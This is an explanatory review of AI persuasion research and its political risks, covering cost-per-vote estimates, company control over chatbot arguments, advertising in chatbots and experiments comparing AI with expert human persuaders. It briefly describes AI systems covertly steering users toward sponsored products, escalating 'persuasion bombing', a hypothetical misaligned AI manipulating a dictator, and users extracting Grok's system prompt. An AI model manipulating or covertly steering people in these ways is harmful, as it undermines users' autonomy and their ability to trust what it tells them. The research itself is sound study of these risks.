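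The combination could also change how opinion moves through a society. New ideas usually spread from person to person, which gives critics time to respond. Burtell and Woodside worry that a system able to persuade millions of people directly could cause an "ideological shock" that political institutions are unprepared for. Hinds and colleagues suggest that the main risk may come from the speed, scale and coordination of AI messages rather than the persuasiveness of any one message. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human canvassers make different ones. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that societies find the truth partly because individuals learn separately and adapt to what they find, and that mass nudging by AI systems could suppress this process even if each nudge were well meant.

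None of this requires a new psychological mechanism. El-Sayed, Brown and their co-authors (2024) list six mechanisms of AI persuasion: trust and rapport, anthropomorphism, personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies and changes to the choices on offer. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) applies them to search and advertising. Human persuaders have always used most of these mechanisms. Anthropomorphism, the tendency to treat a machine as a person, is the only one that no human persuader can exploit in conversation, though it produces ordinary trust. The case for a new kind of influence therefore depends on the defence test, specifically on whether voters were relying on persuaders being either few or public.

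### The forecast of super-persuasive AI

Some writers expect AI to become far more persuasive than any human. MacAskill and Moorhouse include super-persuasion among the challenges of a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress. They also warn of the opposite danger, that people will protect themselves by refusing to listen to good arguments as well as bad ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, according to a post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

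The forecast has some basis in how these systems work. A model can draft many replies and send the one that another program predicts will be most persuasive, which Burtell and Woodside compare to having a team of speechwriters. It can also adjust its approach based on the results of earlier conversations, and it may soon have had more conversations than any doctor or salesperson could have in a lifetime.

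Companies would have reasons to build such a system even if none wanted to control people's beliefs. *Sociotechnical Implications* notes that advertisements written for one person can make money, and that platforms reward whatever holds attention. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect demand for very human-like AI, including companions and imitations of dead relatives, and people are likely to trust such systems more. Burtell and Woodside note that obvious falsehoods make a product look unreliable, which gives companies a reason to remove them. Companies have much less reason to remove plausible falsehoods that users are unlikely to catch.

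A company cannot train a model to persuade without some measure of success, and advertisers have often been unable to tell whether their ads worked. A chatbot that recommends a product and then takes the order would make sales much easier to trace. Changes in political beliefs would remain harder to measure, because a campaign cannot see how someone voted.

### From better than any human to irresistible

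An AI could be more persuasive than any human without being irresistible, because a ranking doesn't measure the size of an effect. If the best canvasser in the city changes three minds in every hundred, an AI that changed six would be twice as good and would still fail to persuade the other 94 people. Chess can obscure this difference because the stronger player nearly always wins. But even a chess program that nobody can beat on equal terms would lose to an ordinary player if it started without most of its pieces, and persuaders rarely start on equal terms. The tram voter can close the chat window, and she has friends she trusts and her own experience of the buses.

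Persuasion is also harder to practise than chess. Programs can become very strong at chess by playing against themselves. Burtell and Woodside describe a program trained the same way on Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, in a version without conversation. It played above the human standard in the two-player game, but extremely badly alongside programs trained on human games, whose habits it had never encountered. Cicero, a later system from Meta that could negotiate in writing, predicted what human players intended and came first in an online tournament against 21 people. But it won mostly through strategy. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games in 2024 and found that Cicero outplayed people but still struggled with deception and persuasion.

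A super-persuasive AI would therefore probably need real people to practise on. The largest AI companies have hundreds of millions of users, but they can record clicks and purchases much more easily than a change of mind that lasts until polling day.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, says in a talk quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that the brain is a good place for a superintelligent system to find something to exploit, because we don't understand exactly how it works. If the brain does have a hidden weakness of this kind, AI could be more dangerous than a very good canvasser, and it would meet the mechanism test. Nobody can rule out such a weakness, but our ignorance of the brain is not evidence for one, and Vicary's cinema experiment shows how readily people believe that one exists.

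Other AI systems might also protect people. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes the argument of AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects everyone to have a personal assistant at least as capable as the systems trying to persuade them. The assistant would block manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. This could work against strangers, but a voter wants to hear some arguments that might change her mind, and the assistant would have to distinguish those from manipulative ones. It would not protect her from the assistant itself, which would decide what she sees and already have her trust.

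*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a pushy salesman is the wrong picture of the danger. People will have good reason to believe a system that keeps being right and useful, and they may not notice when something it tells them is off. Doctors and financial advisers already have this kind of influence, but a patient can usually get a second opinion from someone who trained elsewhere. A second opinion from another AI system would be worth less if most systems run on the same few models.

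An AI could also do great harm even if most people could easily resist it. Burtell and Woodside worry about what would happen to public discussion if systems became more persuasive than 99 per cent of humans, which is still far from irresistible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that where power is concentrated, an AI might need to win over very few people. Its example is an AI that talks a dictator into serving the AI's goals in return for technological or political advantages. This is closer to a bargain than to persuasion, because a dictator who wanted those advantages might need little convincing.

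## The case that AI persuasion is an old kind of influence

The case for continuity starts from the idea that listeners decide what to believe in the same ways whether the speaker is a neighbour or a chatbot. Forecasts of super-persuasive AI focus instead on the persuader. The strongest version of the case is that AI changes minds by offering reasons and seeming trustworthy, as good persuaders always have, and that people resist it as they resisted earlier persuaders.

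### How people check what they hear

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gives an evolutionary argument for expecting that resistance. Listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to influence listeners, and a falsehood can often do that just as well as the truth. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening did more harm than good. Since people still gain from talking to one another, Sperber and colleagues infer that people are reasonably good at deciding whom and what to trust, and that this ability evolved alongside communication. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to collide with them but still watch where everyone is going.

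Suppose a canvasser tells the tram voter that the tram will halve her journey to work. To understand this, she has to recall some of what she already knows, such as how long the bus takes. Sperber and colleagues think she uses those same beliefs to check whether the claim is plausible. The check is quick, but it covers only those beliefs, because nobody can compare a claim with everything they know. If she finds a conflict, her response depends on how much she trusts the canvasser and how sure she was of her own belief. She may dismiss what he says if she distrusts him, or correct her own belief if it was vague. If she trusts him and is also sure of her belief, she has to stop and think about whether to give up the belief or her trust in him.

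A reliable source must know the truth and also want to share it. A tram line's chief engineer, for example, may know the journey times to the minute and still have a strong motive to exaggerate how fast the trams are. Judging competence and motive separately for each topic takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of trustworthiness, which they form quickly. In one experiment, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second rated its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did.

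A speaker whose claim fails these checks can still argue for it. The canvasser might remind the voter that the tram will have its own lane, which she knew but hadn't connected with journey times. She can then see that his conclusion follows from something she already accepts, so she doesn't have to take his word for it. Sperber and colleagues suspect that reasoning exists mainly to help speakers convince wary listeners and to help listeners tell good arguments from bad ones.

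Some of the evidence comes from children. Two-year-olds often try to correct statements they think are false, and three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert found apparently contrary evidence in adults. He taught people supposed Hopi words with sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". People he distracted during the second step tended to remember false sentences as true, as if belief came first and doubt later. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used sentences whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. This is a good reply, but it also suggests that people check claims less when they don't much care about the subject, and many people don't much care about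 a local ballot measure.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, uses this account in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) to explain why propaganda and advertising often fail. He stresses that vigilance also makes people more open, because someone who can test a claim can risk listening to a stranger.

### A limit on how persuadable people are

McKenna uses this research to argue against Floridi's idea of hypersuasion. If persuasion is hard because listeners are vigilant, a more skilful persuader may not do much better. Past some point a better case for the tram would win no more votes, because the people still voting no can't afford the tax or don't believe anything the city tells them. McKenna suggests there may be limits on how persuadable people are, but does not try to prove it.

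When McKenna was writing, most studies found AI about as persuasive as people, which would fit a limit on persuasion that good human persuaders had already reached. Newer results do not fit a limit at that level. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, so any limit must lie above what those experts can do.

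The same experiments also support continuity because the AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information, faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts matched its persuasiveness. If the AI had found some hidden weakness in the brain, these limits should not have been enough to erase its lead. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who says there is no "sinister magic" in an AI that persuades more when it produces more facts. The facts may be wrong, but people have always found well-informed speakers convincing, as well as some who only sounded well informed.

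Vigilance also does little to limit persuasion by good reasons. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, compares a persuader to a trader who profits by arranging exchanges that leave everyone better off. An AI could look for actions that benefit both its owner and the listener, then show the listener true evidence that she would gain. Her checks would give her no reason to object, because the evidence is sound and the action does benefit her. Binder thinks a sufficiently intelligent system could be far better than any human at this kind of persuasion alone. Vigilance may therefore limit what AI can talk people into much more than how often it changes their minds.

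### The cost of getting people to listen

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion". Their participants have signed up to read long, dense messages, whereas a canvasser first has to stop the voter from closing the door. Participants also treat the chatbot as a trusted source by default and probably don't hold their views very strongly.

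Even when a conversation changes someone's mind, the change may not last. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, expects whatever first led a person to a belief to reassert itself afterwards. The tram voter may be persuaded on Tuesday, but a heating bill on Friday may revive her doubts. Stafford adds that people who have heard one side will probably hear the other, especially during an election, and the tram's opponents can use the same models as its supporters. That protects her only if the two sides can reach her about equally often. People also hold weak views outside experiments, and campaigns look for undecided voters in particular.

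The attention problem is easier to measure. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of winning one vote by chatbot and by ordinary advertising. In the first experiment, a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. The researchers then tried to get people to talk to a chatbot outside the experiment by advertising on Meta's platforms, with and without a $1 payment. They also calculated the cost of using Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

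| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Simon gives the range in the published version as $48 to $75. The comparison depends heavily on the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent. The estimate uses 1 per cent for advertisements but assumes that chatbots keep their whole effect. If advertisements keep 14 per cent, they would cost about $7 a vote by the same arithmetic, far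 less than any of the chatbots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be overstating what chatbots can do, because the people they recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those they reached through Meta.

Results from newer models shift the estimate in the other direction. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that chatbots raised support on the same immigration question by 20.3 points on average, against 13.5 for a campaign video. If that ratio lasted, a vote won by chatbot would cost about a third less. But they measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, and the cost estimate depends on the effect that remains a month later.

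The most expensive option in the table costs about twice as much as the cheapest, so a campaign manager could read it as an ordinary choice between suppliers, and the estimate looks like a difference of degree rather than of kind. The chatbots were also harder to scale up. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for perhaps 5,500 votes. On Meta, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

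A conversation cost $3.68 through unpaid Meta advertisements, of which about five cents went on running the model. If the model had been free, each vote would still have cost about $73. Cheaper AI therefore helps very little when a campaign has to buy attention. The estimate applies much less to a company whose assistant people already consult every day, because that company doesn't have to buy their attention.

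### Cues that a machine does not give

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that chatbots may get past people's vigilance without deceiving anyone, because the cues it relies on mean something different when they come from a machine. A person who talks fluently about how to finance a tram has usually studied the subject, whereas a language model is just as fluent when it is wrong. A person who patiently answers questions for an hour gives up that time, while the model gives up nothing and has no visible stake in the vote.

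Maynard calls features such as a chatbot's fluency and patience "honest non-signals". They are real, but they don't indicate the knowledge or goodwill that they would in a person. Customers discount puffery because they know that boasting takes little effort and that the advertiser wants a sale, but a chatbot's answers don't make it obvious how little effort they took or whether someone stands to gain from them. People tend to accept what a speaker tells them if they look for reasons to doubt it and find none. Reputation could also mislead them, if they trust an assistant about trams because it was right about recipes.

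Some of the missing cues were never very useful. Sperber and colleagues review research showing that people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even with training and even when the liars are three years old. So the tram voter loses less than she might think by not seeing the canvasser's face. She can still check what a chatbot tells her against the bus timetable. If Maynard is right, a chatbot mainly impairs her judgement of whether a source is competent and means well.

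The best evidence for a mismatch comes from experiments that change only what people believe about the source. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, which suggests that participants in the main studies saw little point in arguing with it. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people reading written messages were also more receptive to the case against their own view when the researchers told them an AI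 had written it.

A debate experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. According to Reason, participants who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. But they had only guessed this, so something else about those debates could explain both the guess and the change of mind. The researchers speculate that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less.

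Other results conflict with these. When Chen and colleagues had a chatbot introduce itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, it was equally persuasive to both groups, immediately and five weeks later. In the debate study in the first section, people who suspected they were dealing with an AI became more critical. The topic may matter, since few people care much about when to exercise and many have firm views on immigration. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation directly.

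None of these experiments tests Maynard's claim about fluency. Psychologists have good evidence that statements feel truer when they are easy to process, but the idea that this leads people to overrate chatbots is conjecture. Maynard presents the whole account as a hypothesis and speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others.

Checking an AI's advice may not be enough either. MIT Sloan describes a study of consultants who questioned a language model's recommendations. The model first responded with more statistics supporting its original conclusion, then with more emotional language when they pushed further. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". The consultants were vigilant enough to ask for justification, but each challenge brought more persuasion. Human advisers also defend their advice harder when a client doubts it, so a comparison with them would have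 made the study more informative.

A mismatch between human vigilance and AI persuasion might not last. Maynard points out that vigilance is partly learned, and that people became more sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century. The mismatch might not be new in kind either, since con artists are also fluent, attentive and apparently disinterested, and people have long been learning to recognise them. But con artists are rare, and people have learned most of what they know about trust from speakers for whom being patient takes time and effort.

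### Weak in practice and the same in kind

People who argue for continuity often conflate two claims, that AI persuasion is weak in practice and that it is the same in kind as earlier persuasion. Either can be true without the other. Subliminal messages were arguably a new kind of influence, but their effects are small. Conversely, a campaign that could send a patient, well-briefed canvasser to every door for an hour might well win the tram vote without influencing voters in any new way.

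The first claim may well be true for now. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) guesses that AI's overall persuasiveness is between an ordinary person's and an ordinary professional's. Linch gives more weight to the small effect visible in the world than to the experiments, and notes that the canvassers whom AI beat at fundraising were collecting only fractions of a pound from each person. This estimate is moderately uncertain and could change quickly if people came to rely on assistants for political advice.

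The second claim depends on how AI changes minds. The result with the slowed-down AI is evidence for it, because it suggests that the AI was doing what the debaters did, only faster and with more material. Low response rates and expensive conversations are not evidence for it, because they don't bear on how the AI persuades. People may also be less guarded with machines than with one another, which would count against the claim. Tomaino's experiments are a reason to take that possibility seriously, but they can't show whether people will still be less guarded after years of arguing with chatbots.

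## The case that control over arguments matters more than their power

A few companies could do harm by deciding which arguments a society hears, even if no AI ever argues better than a good canvasser. McKenna defends this position in *Sophistry on steroids?* (*AI & Society*) as a middle way between Floridi's alarm and the view that AI adds little to older forms of mass persuasion. The position is compatible with most of the evidence for continuity between AI and older persuasion, because a company could control which arguments people hear even if those arguments change minds in familiar ways.

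### The marketplace of arguments

McKenna's "marketplace of arguments" is the set of arguments that people draw on when they discuss moral, political and social issues. Most disputed questions have good arguments on more than one side, and nobody can think of all of them alone, so people rely on one another for them. Friends supply them in conversation, while in public debate they come largely from the media, think tanks and universities. Ideally, the arguments people come across are a fair sample of those that exist and include the main ones on every side.

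The Sophistry Argument begins with the fact that a language model is not committed to anything it argues. A canvasser either believes in the tram or has to look as if he does. A model will argue that eating meat is wrong and then, on request, that there is nothing wrong with it. McKenna compares this to the Sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument for a fee and have a reputation, perhaps undeserved, for helping anyone win any debate. The comparison proves little by itself, because a lack of commitment can be harmless and people with a stake in an outcome often lie about it.

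The more serious worry is how many arguments AI can produce and who owns the models. A person needs hours to write a case for the tram and then has to find somewhere to publish it, whereas a company with a language model can produce thousands of versions in minutes. Very few companies have the money, skills and infrastructure to build the leading models. McKenna concludes that these companies could come to control the balance of arguments on almost any issue. Even well-meaning companies would pose this danger, because they could be wrong about which arguments are sound.

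In *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, McKenna (2026) restates the position and adds a reply to the argument from epistemic vigilance. A firm can dominate a market by selling an ordinary product cheaply and in bulk, and arguments only about as persuasive as good human ones could dominate in the same way. Sheer volume might overwhelm a person's vigilance, since someone who could check ten arguments about the tram cannot check ten thousand.

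The two papers describe different dangers. In the first, a few companies choose the balance of arguments, and voters may hear too little from one side. In the second, people with many different commitments use AI to flood voters with arguments from all sides. Both could happen at once if rival campaigns rent the same few models. But more competition among AI companies would help with the first problem and might make the second worse.

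Producing arguments cheaply is not enough to cause either problem, because someone still has to pay for people's attention, which was the main expense in Chen and colleagues' cost estimates. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also points out that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. That supports McKenna's emphasis on quantity, but the quantity that matters is the number of arguments people read. The most worrying companies are therefore those that already have an audience. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

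### Losing the people who understand

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that someone who knows only their own side of a question knows little even about that. Few people know both sides of many questions, but they can usually rely on others who do. The tram voter may be unable to explain the case against the tram, but that matters less if some of her neighbours can.

McKenna's Millian Argument is that AI could leave a society with nobody to rely on. Books and computers store information, but until recently someone had to read a large body of evidence to summarise it. A language model can now summarise evidence that nobody has read. Over time, people might keep their conclusions but lose the ability to explain or criticise them.

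McKenna is undecided about this. Nobody has explained how access to summaries would make people stop arguing or stop looking at evidence for themselves, and without that explanation the argument seems alarmist. The Argument's *Who is arguing for?* similarly argues that most people did little research before chatbots existed, so AI probably displaces the thinking of few people.

That may be true, but a small number could still matter a lot. If the only two reporters who read a city's transport budgets start relying on summaries, probably nobody else will read the budgets. The Millian Argument would be more convincing if it were more about specialists like these and less about the public. McKenna does fully accept one part of the argument, that AI has changed people's relationship to recorded knowledge about as much as the invention of writing did. Nobody alive when writing began could have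 predicted its results.

### Unequal access and the power of suppliers

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. The first is unequal access. Large companies, political campaigns and governments already spend heavily on persuasion, and they are best placed to get the most capable systems and use them widely. *Defending against AI Lobbyists*, from Schneier on Security, similarly predicts that AI lobbyists will be available mainly to the richest people and groups, as human lobbyists are.

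The second way would work even if everyone had the same access, because the companies that build the models can decide which positions the models will argue for. Suppose both tram campaigns use the same company's model, and it writes fluently in favour of the tram but adds a caveat to every sentence against it. The company would be giving the pro-tram campaign an advantage, even though neither campaign has more money or better technology.

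Suppliers also affect how much of the argument is true. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. If audiences can't tell the difference, accuracy depends mostly on the people who train and instruct the model.

Hackenburg and colleagues also give the opposite case. Cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. It could even leave citizens better informed, as long as the AI is more accurate than the campaigning it replaces and doesn't overwhelm people with claims. *Who is arguing for?* gives a similar reason for optimism, which is that the quality of the arguments themselves should matter more once everyone can make a case sound cogent.

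The hopeful case is plausible for groups that have members but no money for writers. A residents' association could use AI to answer every objection to its plan by the next morning. AI would do less for a group that nobody has heard of, which would still have to pay for attention. The hopeful case also doesn't address the power of suppliers, since the residents' association would be using somebody else's model.

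### Companies that changed what a chatbot says

The clearest examples of a supplier's influence come from Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Like most chatbots, Grok follows a system prompt, standing instructions that the company writes and users normally don't see. In February 2025 users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction, which it said an employee had added without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, and began publishing Grok's prompts.

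Other changes were deliberate. In July 2025 xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler, and xAI deleted the instruction. The same week, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates, one of Musk's concerns. *The New York Times* later asked successive versions of Grok a set of political questions. The July changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right but about a third to the left, so xAI's control was far from precise.

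Other companies have influenced what their chatbots tell people by making them refuse some questions. Google restricted what its chatbot Gemini would say about elections in 2024. The restriction applied to every party, which makes it much less worrying than an instruction to protect the owner's reputation. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in early 2025, users found that it would not discuss the 1989 killings in Tiananmen Square.

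These cases show that suppliers can quickly change what a chatbot says about politics to everyone who uses it, but not that the changes altered anyone's beliefs. The failures were easy to spot because Grok was replying in public on X and some of its replies were bizarre. A slight change of emphasis in private conversations would have been much harder to notice.

### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising gives suppliers a more ordinary reason to influence answers. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free plan and low-cost Go plan. By late August the business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and the advertisements were available in 89 countries.

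OpenAI has competitors in this market. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared the companies' official positions in May. Microsoft was selling advertisements in Copilot and keeping them separate from the answers. Google was showing advertisements above and below AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and in some markets inside the summaries.

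In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that advertisements will not influence answers, that it will label them and set them apart visually, and that advertisers will not see anyone's conversations. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply, while a separate system uses a language model to interpret the conversation and propose suitable advertisements. Advertisers then compete in an auction that takes relevance into account.

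OpenAI has already relaxed some of its limits on advertising. It at first kept advertisements away from health, mental health and politics. In August, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had begun to accept some health and finance advertising, and that its rules had changed four times since March. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which lets a user who clicks on an advertisement start a conversation with a chatbot that the advertiser sponsors. The user chooses to talk to the chatbot, but it can answer their objections as a salesperson would.

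OpenAI said in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but people could trust ChatGPT even if it was steering them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how much a chatbot could steer people's choices. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored".

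| How participants chose | Share choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The first two results were statistically indistinguishable, so moving from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference until the chatbot was told to persuade. The label did not detectably reduce the effect. In the third group, only 22 per cent of participants reported noticing any bias. The chatbots seemed to succeed less by praising sponsored books than by hedging about the others or describing them briefly and flatly. Choosing a book is different from voting on a ballot measure, though, and the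 participants had little to lose from a poor choice. The researchers had also asked them not to look the books up elsewhere.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test by Wu and colleagues, in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently favoured it. The newer paper found that a short request from the user could largely prevent such recommendations, but this helps only users who think to make the request.

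Both experiments tested a practice that OpenAI says it doesn't follow. The chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, which is closer to how ChatGPT's advertisements work now, had little effect. But the second and third rows of the table differ by an instruction to the model, which a company could add without changing anything users see. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, notes that Google and Facebook also began with modest, harmless-looking advertisements, and that OpenAI has reserved the right to add new formats.

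### Press barons, broadcasters and platform owners

Concentrated control over arguments is much older than AI. Lord Beaverbrook told a British royal commission in 1948 that he ran the *Daily Express* purely to make propaganda. Yet he and Lord Rothermere, who owned the *Daily Mail*, had campaigned unsuccessfully in 1930 and 1931 to force out the Conservative leader, Stanley Baldwin.

Later media owners may have had more success in swaying voters. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated in 2007 that the arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican vote share in a town by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz studied British newspapers that switched their support to Labour before the 1997 election, and estimated that the papers won over 10 to 25 per cent of their readers. That is far more than a typical campaign advertisement achieves, perhaps because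 the readers already trusted the paper. People who consult the same AI assistant every day might respond similarly.

These owners all have the kind of power that the philosopher Keith Harris describes in *On Epistemic Domination*, on the Blog of the APA. One party epistemically dominates another when it can control the evidence available to them and they can't do the same in return. It dominates them even if it never uses this power, so on this account an AI company with perfectly balanced answers still dominates its users to some degree. Harris thinks that having many media to choose from greatly weakens such power, and that heavy-handed control makes people suspicious and sends them elsewhere. Grok's behaviour in May 2025 was an example of heavy-handed control.

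AI makes it easier to avoid that suspicion. Anyone could buy the *Daily Express* and see what Beaverbrook was promoting, and social media users still read posts that other people wrote, whoever owns the platform. A chatbot writes its own answers, mostly in private conversations. Beaverbrook also needed editors and reporters, who could object or resign, whereas by xAI's account a single employee changed Grok's instructions in February 2025.

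The larger difference is that an AI company can supply arguments to both sides, while Beaverbrook never wrote his rivals' editorials. If campaigns, journalists and voters all use a few models to draft and check their arguments, a bias in one model can appear in arguments from several sides and look like independent agreement. This part of McKenna's position has the weakest precedent, although news agencies, which supply the same reports to competing papers, come fairly close.

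The danger would be smaller if people could easily change suppliers. Building a leading model is extremely expensive, but anyone with suitable hardware can run one of the many models that companies have released for download, and a user can put the same question to two chatbots in a minute. It is unclear how many people do either. McKenna doubts that regulation can cure market domination. That seems too pessimistic, since governments have often limited how many newspapers or television stations one owner may hold. Regulating the balance of arguments would be harder, because people who disagree about politics will usually disagree about what a fair sample of the arguments is. Musk, for example, presented his changes to Grok as corrections of a bias.

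## How far AI moves opinions in conversation, compared with people

A company that controls what a chatbot argues can change public opinion only as much as those arguments persuade people. Researchers measure how persuasive the arguments are with experiments that have nearly the same basic design.

Suppose the tram voter takes part. She first rates, from 0 to 100, how far she agrees that the city should build the tram. A computer then randomly assigns her to a typed conversation with either a persuader who argues for the tram or a chatbot that discusses something non-political. Afterwards she rates her agreement again. If the people who talked to the persuader average 60 on this second rating and the others, the control group, average 47, the persuasive effect is 13 percentage points.

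Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything except the conversation. The control group also shows how much ratings drift when people answer the same question twice. Comparing the groups doesn't rule out politeness, since someone who has just spent 15 minutes with a persuader may give the answer the researchers seem to want. An average of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that one person in four moved 52 and the rest didn't move.

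### AI against experienced persuaders

In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI changed opinions more than canvassers and debaters did. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, most of them about one of ten British policy questions. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to argue mainly by giving information.

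The AI moved opinion by about 13 points. The table shows how four groups of people did at the same task, in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect over control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers among 1,154 entrants to a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
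| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers let the debaters, who included four world champions, choose the policy questions by vote, and gave them three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours to research them. The debaters also earned more per conversation the better they did relative to the AI, and the best could win £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they did no better than the talented amateurs from the tournament. This may be because they could not use their voices or faces in typed chat. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do better in person, but cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

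Group averages could hide a few unusually persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each of 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. None beat the AI. The best was a debater whose estimated effect was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's. The AI was also ahead on all ten policy questions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

The AI's lead was largest among people who initially disagreed with the position it was defending. This is partly expected, because someone who already rates a policy at 90 has little room to move. But it also means the AI did best with the people a campaign most needs to win over.

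All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or a doctor they had known for years might do much better than any of them. The researchers also did not test politicians or experienced salespeople.

### Donations, and what remained months later

People can change their survey answers without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used real money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 canvassers from Appco, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Others talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation achieves. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p.

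The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more. But a small survey bonus is easier to give away than the monthly payment street fundraisers usually ask for, and skill at getting people to donate one may not carry over to the other.

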